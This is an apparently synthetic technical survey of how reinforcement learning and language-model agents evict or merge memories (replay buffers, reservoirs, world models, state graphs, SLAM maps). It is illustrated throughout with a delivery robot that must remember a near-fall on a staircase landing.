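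However, variety was harmful in another task from the 2018 experiments, in which the agent had to position a steel ball with four electromagnets. An agent that kept only recent data outperformed one that kept everything, and adding random states to the buffer made performance worse. The magnetic forces change sharply with the ball's position, so the network has to be very accurate in the states the agent visits. Old data from other states seems to reduce that accuracy. Even much larger networks trained on all the data did worse than small ones trained on recent data.

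### Why FIFO can still be hard to beat

Korniak and colleagues tried evicting transitions by estimated value, advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state) and novelty. None of these rules improved on FIFO. These results are weak evidence on their own, because the tests were preliminary and the paper reports them in one paragraph of an appendix, without scores or a list of tasks.

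A better-documented result in the same paper also favours recent data. When one network learned 20 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, a FIFO buffer of about 300,000 transitions outperformed one of a million. But a buffer of a million did best when the network sampled recent transitions more often. The network therefore benefited from training more on new data, without having to discard the old data.

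These results are consistent with those from the five intersections, because the agents faced different problems. Korniak and colleagues' humanoid network learned its 20 tasks at the same time, with a separate buffer for each. FIFO could evict old attempts at walking, but new ones kept arriving. In the intersection experiment, right-turn data stopped arriving when the task changed, so FIFO soon evicted all of it. In Korniak and colleagues' standard single-task runs, the buffer held a million transitions and the run lasted a million steps, so the buffer never had to evict anything and a benchmark like that can't expose a bad eviction rule.

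Recent data also has an advantage when the policy is improving, because old transitions come from a less skilled agent that visited different states. Fedus and colleagues measured this on 14 Atari games. They fixed the buffer at one million transitions and varied the age of its oldest data, counted in training updates. When the oldest data was 2.5 million updates old, the median score was 57% below the standard Rainbow agent's. At 250,000 updates it matched the standard agent's, and at 25,000 it was 17% higher. Some of this gain may have come from extra experience, because the agents with newer data also played more between updates.

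A reservoir has the opposite problem, since half of its records always come from the first half of the agent's life. Kobayashi tested a modified reservoir on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a different goal in each episode. Kobayashi replaced the n in a plain reservoir's acceptance probability, N/n, with a counter that grows much more slowly. In one version, the probability becomes

N/f(n), where f(n) ≈ N(1 + ln(n/N)).

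With 512 slots and about 500,000 records, the plain reservoir was accepting 0.1% of new records by the end, and the modified one about 13%. In the hardest version of the task, the modified reservoir improved the average return from −16.1 to −8.1 (closer to zero is better). Splitting the reservoir into two stages and filtering out records that seemed wrong or outdated improved it only a little more, to −7.6, so most of the benefit came from continuing to accept new data.

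The drawback is that old records no longer have the same chance of being in memory as new ones. By the end of the run, each stored record has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being overwritten at every step, so it lasts about 4,000 more steps on average. Practically nothing from the first half of the run would remain. The arm could do without those old records because it kept meeting new goals of the same kind, but a robot that had its only near-fall in the first week would still need the record of it.

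Most of these studies measure success by average return, which gives rare situations little weight. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for a delivery, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and also misses out on the 100 for that delivery. If a new eviction rule raises the return from routine deliveries by 1% but causes one fall per 1,000 deliveries, the robot gains 1 point per delivery and loses 0.2, so the new rule has the higher average return.

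Fedus and colleagues' results show a mild version of this problem. In a buffer of ten million transitions, cutting the age of the oldest policy from 2.5 million updates to 250,000 improved scores on most games. Only the breakdown by game showed that scores fell sharply on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare and agents have to explore extensively to find them. Agents that trained only on data from the newest policies seemed unable to find those rewards.

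### Surprise with a quota for each task

Surprise has done better in more recent work on language models. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, trained a language model called T5 on 15 text datasets in sequence. They measured the surprise of an example with T tokens as

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

which is high when the model finds the text improbable. The buffer kept the most surprising examples from each dataset. After the last dataset, the model's average accuracy across all 15 was 72.1%, against 69.1% with a reservoir. In a shorter sequence of four datasets, the difference was only 0.3 points. Replay itself mattered far more than the choice of rule, because a comparable model trained on the 15 datasets without replay ended at 4.2%.

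The surprise-based method also had advantages that the reservoir lacked. The training program was given the start and end of each task, allotted every task the same number of slots, and in some versions added examples only after the model had finished training on a task. To separate the effect of these advantages from that of surprise, Hazard and colleagues also tested a buffer that followed the same procedure but chose its examples at random. The table shows final accuracy in per cent on the long sequence.

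| Examples in buffer | Reservoir | Random, with equal quotas | Surprise, with equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| 300 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| 500 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| 1,500 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

On average, switching from a reservoir to random choice with quotas added 2.3 points. Choosing by surprise instead of at random added another 0.7, though it added nothing with the smallest buffer. About three-quarters of the average gain therefore came from the quotas and the later update. The later update may matter because a reservoir takes in examples of the current task during training, and these displace examples of earlier tasks just when those are needed for replay.

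Quotas probably also explain much of the difference from the intersection experiment. There, records from all five tasks competed for the same slots, so records from a task with large errors could displace those from a task the car had mastered. With quotas, a surprising example can displace only examples from its own task. Hazard and colleagues also found that surprise worked well when they measured it after training on a task (73.1%), even though it then selects what the network has failed to learn. This suggests that selecting such examples is not the only problem with surprise.

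Another likely reason is that a large error means something different in the two settings. In the text datasets, the correct answer is fixed, so a surprising example is usually a hard or unusual one with a reliable label. In reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error compares one of the network's estimates with another, and both change during training, so a large error may reflect a poor estimate as much as an informative event. Correct answers were also fixed in Isele and Cosgun's digit tests, where selecting examples by surprise did fairly well.

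Language alone doesn't explain the improvement. Hazard and colleagues note that surprise also did poorly when Araujo and colleagues (2022) compared eviction rules for language models. In their own tests, accuracy fell to 61.2%, well below the reservoir's, when they scored only the surprise of the label, which is often a single word. They think the buffer filled up with the few most surprising classes and left out others entirely, which is the same crowding problem within a single task.

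Hazard and colleagues also suggest that surprising examples change the network's weights a lot, so a small set of them can replace much of the original training data. This may account for the part of the gain that quotas don't explain. But the method still depends on known task boundaries, which they name as its main limitation. The delivery robot has no such boundaries, because it records corridors, lifts and landings in one continuous stream. Even if someone divided that stream into tasks, the near-fall would be a single record within "deliveries on the third floor", competing with all the others for that task's slots.

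## How forgetting changes a world model

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned its policy or value estimates directly from the buffer. An agent can instead use the buffer to train a world model, then learn its policy from the model's predictions. Eviction then affects behaviour by changing those predictions, to which the policy adapts.

### Learning to act inside predictions

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, repeats three steps. First, it draws sequences of past steps from its replay buffer and trains the world model on them. The model compresses each image into a short code z and carries a running summary h from one step to the next:

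hₜ₊₁ = GRU(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ),

where GRU is a kind of recurrent network and a is the action. From hₜ₊₁ alone, the model learns to predict the next code before it receives the next image. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode ends.

Second, the agent freezes the model's weights and trains its policy on imagined experience. Starting from a state in the buffer, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next code and the reward. This repeats for perhaps 15 steps, and another network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the last step. The policy shifts towards actions with high predicted returns. Third, the agent follows the policy in the real environment and adds the new episodes to the buffer.

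An evicted record is therefore lost both as training data for the model and as a starting point for practice. The model still predicts what happens in the missing region, using what it learned elsewhere. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 points and takes the robot 60 steps by the corridor or 45 across the landing. With γ = 0.99, the corridor route is worth 55 points at the start and the landing route 64. If one crossing in five ends after 20 steps in a fall that loses 100 points, the landing route is worth only about 35. The policy learns to use the corridor if the model predicts the falls, but learns to cross the landing if the model was trained only on level floor.

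Further practice inside the model can't expose this mistake, because the model generates the outcomes. The robot can discover it only by crossing the real landing. The opposite mistake may last longer. If the model still predicts falls after someone has fenced off the stairs, the robot stays away and collects no evidence that the landing is now safe.

In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) tested the first stage, from buffer to model, fairly directly. A Dreamer agent explored an empty simulated arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. They removed the ball at 1.5 million steps and kept measuring the model's prediction error. They found no sign that the model was forgetting the ball when they left the buffer intact, but the error rose sharply when they cleared the buffer as the ball disappeared. Clearing the whole buffer is more drastic than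 any ordinary eviction rule, but a FIFO buffer also loses every record of the ball if the agent runs for long enough without one.

### Reservoirs for world models

Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of eviction rules in this kind of agent in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DreamerV2 on four tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, for a million steps each. Two tasks involved crossing a room and two a river. The buffer also held a million steps, so under FIFO each new task's data gradually replaced the previous task's.

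The FIFO agent forgot some of what it had learned about the rooms. Reservoir sampling, which gives all past experience an equal chance of being kept, reliably reduced this forgetting, and Kessler and colleagues named the resulting agent Continual-Dreamer. Coverage-based retention also reduced forgetting, but its effect on overall performance was inconsistent. It kept few records of the second room because they looked like those of the first.

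The reservoir also had an unexpected bias, giving a disproportionate share of its space to tasks the agent was still bad at. It stored whole episodes and gave each an equal chance of being kept, but episodes become shorter once an agent has mastered a task. A long, clumsy episode from a new task could therefore displace several short, successful ones from an old task.

In a less balanced test, the agent spent 400,000 steps in a room and then 2.4 million at a river, with a buffer that held 400,000 steps. Neither the reservoir nor coverage preserved the room skill any better than FIFO. An even sample of all the steps would have given the room a seventh of the buffer. Coverage protected the shorter task in Isele and Cosgun's driving experiment, so its failure here may have more to do with the distance measure, which used a fixed network to compare whole episodes, than with the principle.

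Enlarging the buffer reduced forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the harder tasks. One response is to reserve some of the space for recent data. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) gave DreamerV3 a FIFO buffer and a reservoir buffer, each holding 262,144 observations. Both stored experience in chunks of 512 steps, and each training batch was equally likely to come from either. The comparison agent was DreamerV3 with a single FIFO buffer of the same total size.

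The agents learned six Atari games in sequence and, in a separate experiment, six versions of the platform game CoinRun that differed mainly in appearance. Each task lasted about 1.5 million frames, and the single FIFO buffer could hold only the last third of one task. The table gives the median score over five runs, averaged across all six tasks at the end of training. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches an ARROW agent trained on that task alone.

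| Tasks and order | FIFO and reservoir (ARROW) | FIFO only (DreamerV3) |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, original order | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Atari, reversed | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Atari, two shorter rounds | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| CoinRun, original order | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| CoinRun, reversed | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| CoinRun, two shorter rounds | 1.16 | 0.54 |

On Atari, the FIFO agent ended up no better than random play on average, although it had often learned each game well. In the original order, it learned new games faster than ARROW and reached higher peak scores. The CoinRun versions share most of their rules, so training on one preserves much of what the agent learned on the others, and FIFO even did better than ARROW in one order.

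Alyahya and colleagues also varied the split. The next table covers the original task order. Forgetting is the average drop in a task's score from the end of its own training to the end of the run. Learning speed is measured relative to an agent that learns only that task, and 0 means no difference.

| Share of memory given to the reservoir | Atari: forgetting | Atari: learning speed | Atari: final score | CoinRun: final score |
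|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.34 | −0.09 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

As expected, a larger reservoir meant less forgetting and slower learning on Atari. Final scores showed no consistent trend with reservoir size. An even split did worst on both sets of games here but had the best final score in three of the four other comparisons, so much of the difference between splits is probably chance. Giving the reservoir just a quarter of the memory was enough for a large improvement over FIFO alone on Atari. No run used only a reservoir, so the experiment doesn't show how much the FIFO part contributes.

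By the end of the run, the reservoir held about 3% of the agent's experiences, so a single early near-fall would have had about a 3% chance of still being there.

### When old records keep the model wrong

Reservoirs worked well in these experiments partly because the tasks rarely contradicted each other. Kessler and colleagues tested an agent on two tasks that did. They trained it to reach a goal in a set of four rooms, then moved the goal and left everything else the same. In almost every run, the agent could solve only one of the two versions.

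A reservoir is especially slow to recover from such a change. Suppose the robot passes a corridor at a steady rate and has made t records of it when builders move a wall. After n more records, the old ones still make up t/(t + n) of the corridor's records in memory, on average. A robot that has worked in the building for a year needs another year before half its records of that corridor are correct. FIFO would soon delete the old records, but it would also delete everything else the robot hasn't seen recently.

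*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice between stale and lost data with a test that exposes both failures. The environment has two targets. At first, target A gives a reward of 4 and target B gives 2, so the best policy is usually to go to A. The reward at A then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around A that it can't leave. The researchers test it from starting points all over the environment. To succeed, the agent has to learn the new reward at A while keeping what it knew about B and the routes to it.

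DreamerV2 failed this test in two ways on a simulated two-jointed arm. With a large FIFO buffer, its model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at A, which is what a least-squares fit would give if half the examples still showed 4 and half showed 1. With a small FIFO buffer, the model correctly predicted about 1 at A but had completely forgotten the reward at B.

Their solution, local forgetting, deletes old records only near the place the agent is observing now. It needs a measure of nearness. Early in training, the agent acts at random and a network f learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to other states. The network then stays fixed. When a new record arrives from state s, the rule finds every stored record whose starting state sᵢ satisfies

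‖f(s) − f(sᵢ)‖ < D.

If N_local or more of these neighbours already exist, it deletes the oldest and adds the new record. Coverage-based retention also thins out crowded regions, but it doesn't necessarily favour newer records, so outdated ones can survive.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues first added the rule to a deep-learning version of Dyna, an older method that also trains a policy on a model's predictions. With the rule, the agent adapted almost perfectly on a car-and-hill problem and on an 8 × 8 grid. With a FIFO buffer, it never adapted that well for long. The rule also needed far less memory. On the grid, its buffer held about 25,600 transitions, or 100 for each of the 256 possible states, while the best FIFO buffer held 1.8 million.

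On the grid, agents with the two largest FIFO buffers briefly came close to the best possible policy after the change, then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe a temporary balance, in which new records of A outnumber the stale ones but enough old records of other places remain. They attribute the later decline to eviction. Eviction can't fully explain the decline with the largest buffer, which had room for every transition in the run, but old records still became a shrinking share of its training data.

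DreamerV2 and a related agent, PlaNet, learn from sequences, so deleting one transition would leave a gap. For these agents, the rule keeps the old sequence but erases the outdated reward, so the model can still learn from the movement. Both agents then adapted on the simulated arm, and DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved between episodes. All of these tests changed only rewards. If a wall moves, the distances between states change too, and the fixed network f may group the wrong places together.

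### Places the agent no longer visits

Under local forgetting, records of an unvisited place never expire. If the robot avoids the landing after its near-fall, no new records push out the old one, which can stay for years. This makes the rule much better than FIFO or a reservoir at keeping records of rare hazards. But the record also stays if someone fences off the stairs, so the robot's model of an unvisited place is reliable only if the place hasn't changed.

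Giving each neighbourhood its own small FIFO buffer offers less protection against rare accidents in busy places. Suppose a lift door closes on the robot once in every 1,000 trips and the memory keeps the last 100 records from that spot. At any moment, there is only about a 10% chance that the memory contains such an accident. The record of an uneventful trip can replace the record of an accident just as it would replace outdated data. One new record doesn't show whether the door has been repaired or the robot was lucky.

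The robot could lose its memory of the near-fall the same way if the network f gives similar codes to the landing and the corridor outside it. The two places are only a few actions apart, and the robot may pass the fire door several times a day.

Some failures to adapt don't require deletion at all. In Kauvar and colleagues' arena, the agent had seen the new ball for tens of thousands of steps, but its model still represented it poorly. Nothing in the old records was false. They simply took up most of the training, since 50,000 steps after the ball appeared, records from before its arrival still made up 91% of the total. Curious Replay keeps the records and changes how often the agent trains on each one, using the priority

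p = cβ^v + (|L| + ε)^α,

where v is the number of times the agent has already trained on the record and L is the model's error on it. The other symbols are constants. New and badly predicted records get more attention. The agent began interacting with the ball more than six times sooner than with uniform sampling, and the researchers found no evidence of catastrophic forgetting.

Kauvar and colleagues note that they didn't design the method for changes in reward. It might even make such changes harder to learn, because once the model predicts the new reward, records of the old one produce large errors and gain priority. Better sampling can help when useful new records are a small minority, but old records that contradict them may still need to be deleted or labelled as outdated.

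### When the model remembers and the policy forgets

ARROW's scores show that the agent kept its skills, but not whether it did so because its world model stayed accurate. Its 2024 predecessor, WMAR, was based on the hypothesis that an accurate world model would help preserve performance. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) tested the world model and the policy separately.

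A DreamerV3 agent with a buffer that never discarded anything learned four small grid tasks in sequence: unlocking a door, finding a gap in a wall, crossing lava and moving between rooms. It kept three of the skills but lost much of its ability to find the gap. On that task it scored 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6.

Nijjer measured almost no forgetting in the world model. Its ability to distinguish successful steps from unrewarded ones in the gap task was 99%, 106% and 101% of what it had been just after training on that task. It also still recognised the ends of episodes correctly, and the critic's values for old tasks were still high. The agent still had the information its policy needed, but the policy no longer used it.

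Nijjer then froze the model and tried to restore the lost skill using imagined experience alone. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. One run recovered to 0.84 but fell back to 0.38, another dropped to zero and damaged a different skill, and the third never got above 0.57. A simpler method succeeded in all three. The agent imagined many attempts, used the model and critic to score them, and trained the policy to copy the best quarter. This took 2,000 to 7,500 updates and no new experience in the real environment.

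When the agent practised old tasks in this way throughout training, a method Nijjer calls dream rehearsal, it passed all four tasks in every run, and later a sequence of eight. An agent that copied successful episodes directly from the buffer also passed all four, but its average on the gap task was lower (0.68 against 0.82).

A drop in performance is therefore not enough to show that eviction caused it. If this agent had used a FIFO buffer, its loss of skill could easily have been blamed on lost data. But the study doesn't rule out eviction as a cause of forgetting either, because the world model stayed accurate while the buffer still held every old episode. In a two-task test with no replay, success on the first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. Freezing the policy's weights didn't help, because the codes it received from the world model kept changing. Dream rehearsal itself starts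 from stored episodes. The study used only three runs per experiment and simple grid worlds, so the pattern may differ in larger environments.

The lava task shows that even an accurate prediction of danger may not lead to safe behaviour. The first scoring method kept adding predicted value after an imagined episode had ended, so between 10% and 38% of the attempts that the policy learned to copy ended in lava, even though the model was good at recognising when an episode was over. Nijjer fixed this by weighting each predicted reward by the probability that the episode had lasted that long, and by ranking attempts that reached a reward above those that were only predicted to reach one. The share of later evaluations in which the agent passed the lava task rose from 27% to 95%, from 19% to 100% and from 42% to 67%.

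### When the model reads its records directly

When a frozen language model predicts from stored examples, evicting a record makes that record unavailable for the very next prediction. The model still keeps its general knowledge.

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built WorldEvolver, which stores each real transition as text: what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. Before the agent acts, WorldEvolver finds the five stored transitions whose actions are worded most like the proposed action and adds them to the prompt of the model that predicts the next observation. When a prediction is wrong, another call to a language model writes a general rule to prevent the mistake. Later evidence raises or lowers each rule's score, and WorldEvolver leaves a rule out of the prompt when its score is no longer positive.

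With one model, Gemma-4-26B, this raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple experiments. Exact matching penalizes differences in wording, so some of the gain probably came from learning how the simulations phrase their descriptions.

WorldEvolver's store of transitions only grows, so it has no eviction rule to test. The closest experiment cleared the memory before every new trajectory, and the rate of exact matches fell to 43.9% in ALFWorld and 20.7% in ScienceWorld. Clearing the memory before each task, however, lowered the success rate on complete tasks by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, partly because the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a bad prediction matters only if it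 leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct. In a household simulation, an agent that opens the wrong cupboard can open another, but a robot that falls down a staircase may not get a second attempt. A benchmark of recoverable tasks can therefore understate the harm of forgetting.

Searching by action wording would also be a poor way to find the near-fall, because the action was "forward", as it was in thousands of corridor records. The near-fall record could stay in the store without ever reaching the prompt.

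Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, reuse this memory in an agent that imagines up to eight actions before choosing one. They add a second memory, which stores advice for the planner and, unlike the first, has a limit. It keeps successes and failures in separate banks, each holding the 24 most recent records, so only newer failures can push out old ones, no matter how many steps succeed.

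The size of these banks had a modest effect. With 4, 12, 24 and 36 records per bank, the agent solved 62.7%, 64.9%, 65.7% and 63.4% of ALFWorld tasks on a single attempt. In ScienceWorld it solved 36.7%, 44.4%, 46.7% and 42.2%. Four records seem to be too few for ScienceWorld, but the benchmark has only 90 tasks, so the drop from 24 records to 36 is only four tasks. This experiment limited the planner's advice, not the transitions that the world model reads. In a separate test, adding only the world model's memory raised success in ALFWorld from 56.7% to 68.7% but lowered it in ScienceWorld from 38.9% to 36.7%.

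### Storing only what the model can't predict

An agent with a good world model may not need to store everything that happened, because the model can fill in the predictable parts. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemoWM*, turn this idea into an eviction rule for details within a record. They encode each observation as a list of symbols. A world model assigns a probability p to every possible value of each symbol, using the reconstructed past and the agent's actions. Its uncertainty is the entropy

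H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is also the expected number of bits needed to store the true value. MemoWM stores that value if

g(H) × V ≥ λH.

Here g(H) is the estimated chance that the model's best guess is wrong, V is the average effect of such an error on later answers, and λ sets the penalty for storage. If the left side is smaller, MemoWM stores nothing for that symbol and later fills in the most probable value. MemoWM can therefore drop a surprising but useless detail and keep a fairly predictable one if mistakes about it would greatly affect later answers.

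Across five tests of long-term memory, MemoWM answered 42.4% of questions correctly on average, against 39.8% for the best competing system. It used 54% less storage per observation than the most compact competitor.

Whether the rule would keep the near-fall depends on how well calibrated the model is. Suppose one symbol records whether there is floor ahead, and the model gives a 99.9% probability that there is. The entropy is 0.0114 bits. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 times, matching that probability, then g(H) = 0.001, and with λ = 1 the rule stores the symbol when V is at least 11.4. For an error that happens once in a million times, the threshold is 21.4. Rarity alone therefore raises the threshold only slowly, provided V reflects how harmful a mistake would be.

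The rule can discard a symbol it should store if g underestimates the model's error rate. Zeng and colleagues estimate g in advance and keep it fixed during use. Suppose they had estimated it while the fire door was always shut, and the model's real error rate at the open door is one in 100. With V = 10, the rule compares 0.01 with 0.0114 and discards the symbol. With the correct error rate, it would have compared 0.1 with 0.0114 and stored the symbol. If g came from a simple count of past errors, a sample of 1,000 predictions with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would contain no errors 37% of the time. The estimate would then be zero, and the rule would discard the symbol whatever the value of V.

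The agent's observation doesn't prevent this, even though it shows that the floor is missing. MemoWM can't base its decision about whether to discard a value on the value itself, because it has to repeat that decision when it reconstructs the memory, without access to the discarded value. The reconstructed near-fall would have floor where the stairs were, and the model would use that false history to predict the next step. Discarding the floor symbol would also save very little space, since storing it every time would take about 11 bits per 1,000 steps if the model's confidence were justified.

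## Forgetting in state graphs and maps

Deleting one node from a state graph can do far more damage than deleting one transition from a buffer of 300, where similar transitions may make up for the loss. Deleting a node also deletes every route through it or, if the nodes are facts, every inference that relied on it. Merging two nodes can add routes that don't exist, because the merged node has the connections of both places. A planner can then enter by a door that belongs to one place and leave by a door that belongs to the other.

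### Six places and one dangerous landing

Suppose the delivery robot's graph has six places, joined by edges with these lengths in steps:

- depot to corridor, 20
- corridor to landing, 10
- landing to post room, 15
- corridor to kitchen, 15
- kitchen to lift lobby, 10
- lift lobby to post room, 15

The robot can get from the depot to the post room in 45 steps across the landing or 60 through the kitchen. After the near-fall, it put a warning on the landing that adds a penalty of 100 for entering it. The planner always takes the route with the lowest total of steps and penalties.

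| State of the graph | Cost across the landing | Cost through the kitchen | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 145 | 60 | Kitchen |
| Warning evicted | 45 | 60 | Landing |
| Landing evicted | No route | 60 | Kitchen |
| Landing merged with corridor, warning lost | 35 | 60 | Landing |
| Landing merged with corridor, warning kept | 135 | 160 | Landing |

If the robot evicts only the warning, it treats the landing as safe. If it evicts the whole landing, it can still go through the kitchen, but it has no route when cleaners close the kitchen. The complete graph would still contain the route across the landing, marked as dangerous, and the robot could report that to a person. After evicting the landing, the robot may also pass the open fire door again and add the landing as a new place, this time without a warning.

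The merged graph contains a route of 35 steps, which is shorter than any real one because the 10 steps between the corridor and the landing have disappeared. Keeping the warning doesn't help, because every route from the depot now enters the merged place. The warning adds 100 to both routes, so the one through the landing is again the shorter choice. If the planner treated the warning as a ban instead of a penalty, it would find no route. A warning on the move from the landing to the post room would work better after the merger, because the penalty would apply only to that route (135 against 60).

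Forgetting a safe place can also be dangerous. If the robot deletes the kitchen from its map, the only remaining route has a total weight of 145, and a planner that simply takes the route with the lowest weight will cross the landing despite the warning.

### Merging interchangeable places

A rule for merging states needs a way to test whether they are interchangeable, and visual similarity is a poor test. *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (Emmons, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bottle standing near the edge of a table and the same bottle about to fall off. The two images look similar, but the agent can move the bottle to safety only from the first state. If it merged the two, it could plan to save the bottle when it is already too late.

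Their test, two-way consistency, compares states by how many steps it takes to leave them and to reach them. If d(x, y) is the estimated distance from x to y, the method treats states s₁ and s₂ as interchangeable when both of these numbers are at most a threshold τ:

C_out = max over w of |d(s₁, w) − d(s₂, w)|

C_in = max over u of |d(u, s₁) − d(u, s₂)|

Emmons and colleagues' method goes through a replay buffer and adds a state to the graph only if no existing node can stand in for it. They prove that if the shortest route in the full graph has k edges, the route in the sparse graph is at most 2kτ longer, where τ is the threshold for treating two states as interchangeable. With three edges and τ = 2, the route is at most 12 steps longer.

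This guarantee covers path length but not safety. In the six-place graph, distances from the corridor and the landing never differ by more than 10 steps, so with τ = 10 the method could drop the landing. It would measure the distance from the corridor to the post room directly (25 steps), which avoids the false 35-step route, but it would lose the warning. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation ignores damage done on the way to a goal. But their proof works for any distance function, so a designer could include the penalty of 100 in the distance. Distances from the two places would then differ by up to 110, and the method would keep them separate.

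The sparse graph made plans much more reliable. In a simulated maze with thin walls, a planner that stored every state reached 28% of its goals, because its graph contained false edges through the walls. With the sparse graph, it reached all its goals. Both versions had 400,000 steps of cleanup, in which the agent tried to follow its plans and deleted any edge it failed to cross.

In another maze, the agent saw its surroundings through a camera. The table shows the percentage of goals it reached with each way of choosing states.

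| How the graph's states were chosen | Before cleanup | After a million steps of cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.2 | 64.6 |
| By visual similarity | 31.8 | 77.0 |
| By two-way consistency | 38.2 | 92.9 |

Choosing at random which states to forget can remove a bottleneck, such as a doorway that the agent seldom visited but that connects two large areas. A busy area can lose the same share of its states and still have plenty left. Even with two-way consistency, most of the improvement came from cleanup, in which the agent finds false edges by trying them. This is safe for a robot when a wall blocks the edge, but not when the edge crosses a staircase. In a third environment the agent reached only 60.7% of its goals, mainly because the graph joined distant places that looked alike.

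### Moving places to slower storage

A robot can also keep its whole map and limit only the part it searches. *Appearance-Based Loop Closure Detection for Online Large-Scale and Long-Term Operation* (2024) describes RTAB-Map, a mapping program that Labbé and Michaud first presented in 2011. It recognises places by comparing the current camera image with stored ones, which takes longer as the map grows. RTAB-Map therefore compares the current image only with those in a limited working memory and keeps the rest in a database.

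When an image takes too long to process, the program moves the places with the lowest weight to the database, starting with the oldest. A place gains weight when consecutive images of it look alike, and that weight carries over when the robot recognises the place on a later visit. Weight therefore reflects how long and how often the robot has been there. When the robot recognises a place, the program retrieves up to two of its neighbours from the database for each new image, restoring the surrounding map as the robot moves.

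Labbé and Michaud tested this with 5,395 images from two trips round a university campus. Without a time limit, working memory grew to 2,870 places, some images took 10.9 seconds to process, and the program recognised 34% of the places it revisited. With a limit of 0.7 seconds, it held at most 221 places and recognised 51%, with no false matches in either case. The larger memory made matching more sensitive to noise and added more wrong candidates. When memory held at most 69 places, however, the program recognised only 11%.

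In another test, a car in a driving game drove once through one district and then a hundred times through another. After 56 laps of the second district, working memory contained nothing from the first. When the car returned, RTAB-Map created duplicates of the old places and couldn't link them to the originals unless the car retraced its route back from the second district. The old records were still stored, but they were almost as useless as deleted ones because no neighbour was left in working memory to trigger their retrieval. When the car instead drove through the first district about a hundred times, 19 of that district's places were still in working memory after a hundred laps of the second.

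This rule would favour forgetting the landing, because the robot spent only a few seconds there. Labbé and Michaud suggest that events or users could give important places a high weight, or that the program could occasionally sample its database at random, but tested neither idea. They also warn that permanently deleting places from the database by weight could break the map into disconnected pieces, while deleting the oldest places would keep it connected but lose important old ones.

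*RTAB-Map as an Open-Source Lidar and Visual SLAM Library* (2024) reports that memory management kept processing within its time limit but reduced the number of links between revisited places from 2,048 to 1,256. The robot still found most of the links it needed to join maps from two sessions.

The database can also become too large for planning. In *Long-Term Online Multi-Session Graph-Based SPLAM with Memory Management* (2023), it reached 24,002 nodes and 113,368 links after 11 sessions, and planning time grew in proportion. When the robot recognises a place from an earlier visit, the proposed remedy removes the newer node and attaches its links to the older one. It combines the measured displacements along those links, so the merged route doesn't lose steps as it did in the six-place example.

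### Replacing outdated edges

Agents need to remove some edges because they are no longer true. In *AriGraph*, Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024) built a graph memory for a language-model agent that plays text games. The agent turns each observation into short facts, such as "key, is in, locker", which become edges between objects. A language model then compares the new facts with stored facts about the same objects and replaces the stored ones that conflict. When the agent takes the key, "key, is in, inventory" replaces the old edge.

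Two precautions limit the damage from a wrong replacement. The model has instructions to keep the old fact in unclear cases, and the agent stores the full text of every observation, linked to the facts that came from it. If a new fact wrongly replaced the warning about the landing, the agent would still have the description of the near-fall.

These descriptions were especially important in a cooking game, because they contained the recipe. They helped less in a game about tidying a house, where the agent mainly needed to discard outdated locations. In a treasure hunt, the agent with the graph succeeded in about 50 steps, while agents with a full history, a summary or a searchable store of observations all failed.

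The graph also partly compensated for a restricted view in the dungeon game NetHack. An agent that saw only its current room scored 342 points without the graph and 593 with it. An agent that received the whole explored level scored 675. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the results varied widely. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deleting outdated edges, because each changed either the whole memory or a different part of it.

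AriGraph replaces facts when they conflict but doesn't limit how many it stores. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026) set a limit in *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment*, testing memories of 0 to 512 entries. Their agent is in a simulated building with 49 rooms, 18 fixed objects, 18 moving objects, and inner walls that appear and disappear on a schedule. It sees only its current room. At each of 100 steps, it answers a question about where an object is and then moves.

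One agent stored plain facts in a graph and evicted them at random when memory was full. Another labelled each fact with the time it was added, the time it was last used and the number of times it had been used, so it could evict the oldest (FIFO), least recently used (LRU) or least frequently used (LFU) fact. Two neural networks kept a list of observations and dropped the oldest first. With 512 entries, the agent with labelled facts answered 46.5 questions correctly and the better network answered 11.2. The networks did better than the graph agents with 16 entries or fewer, but the graph agents were ahead at 32.

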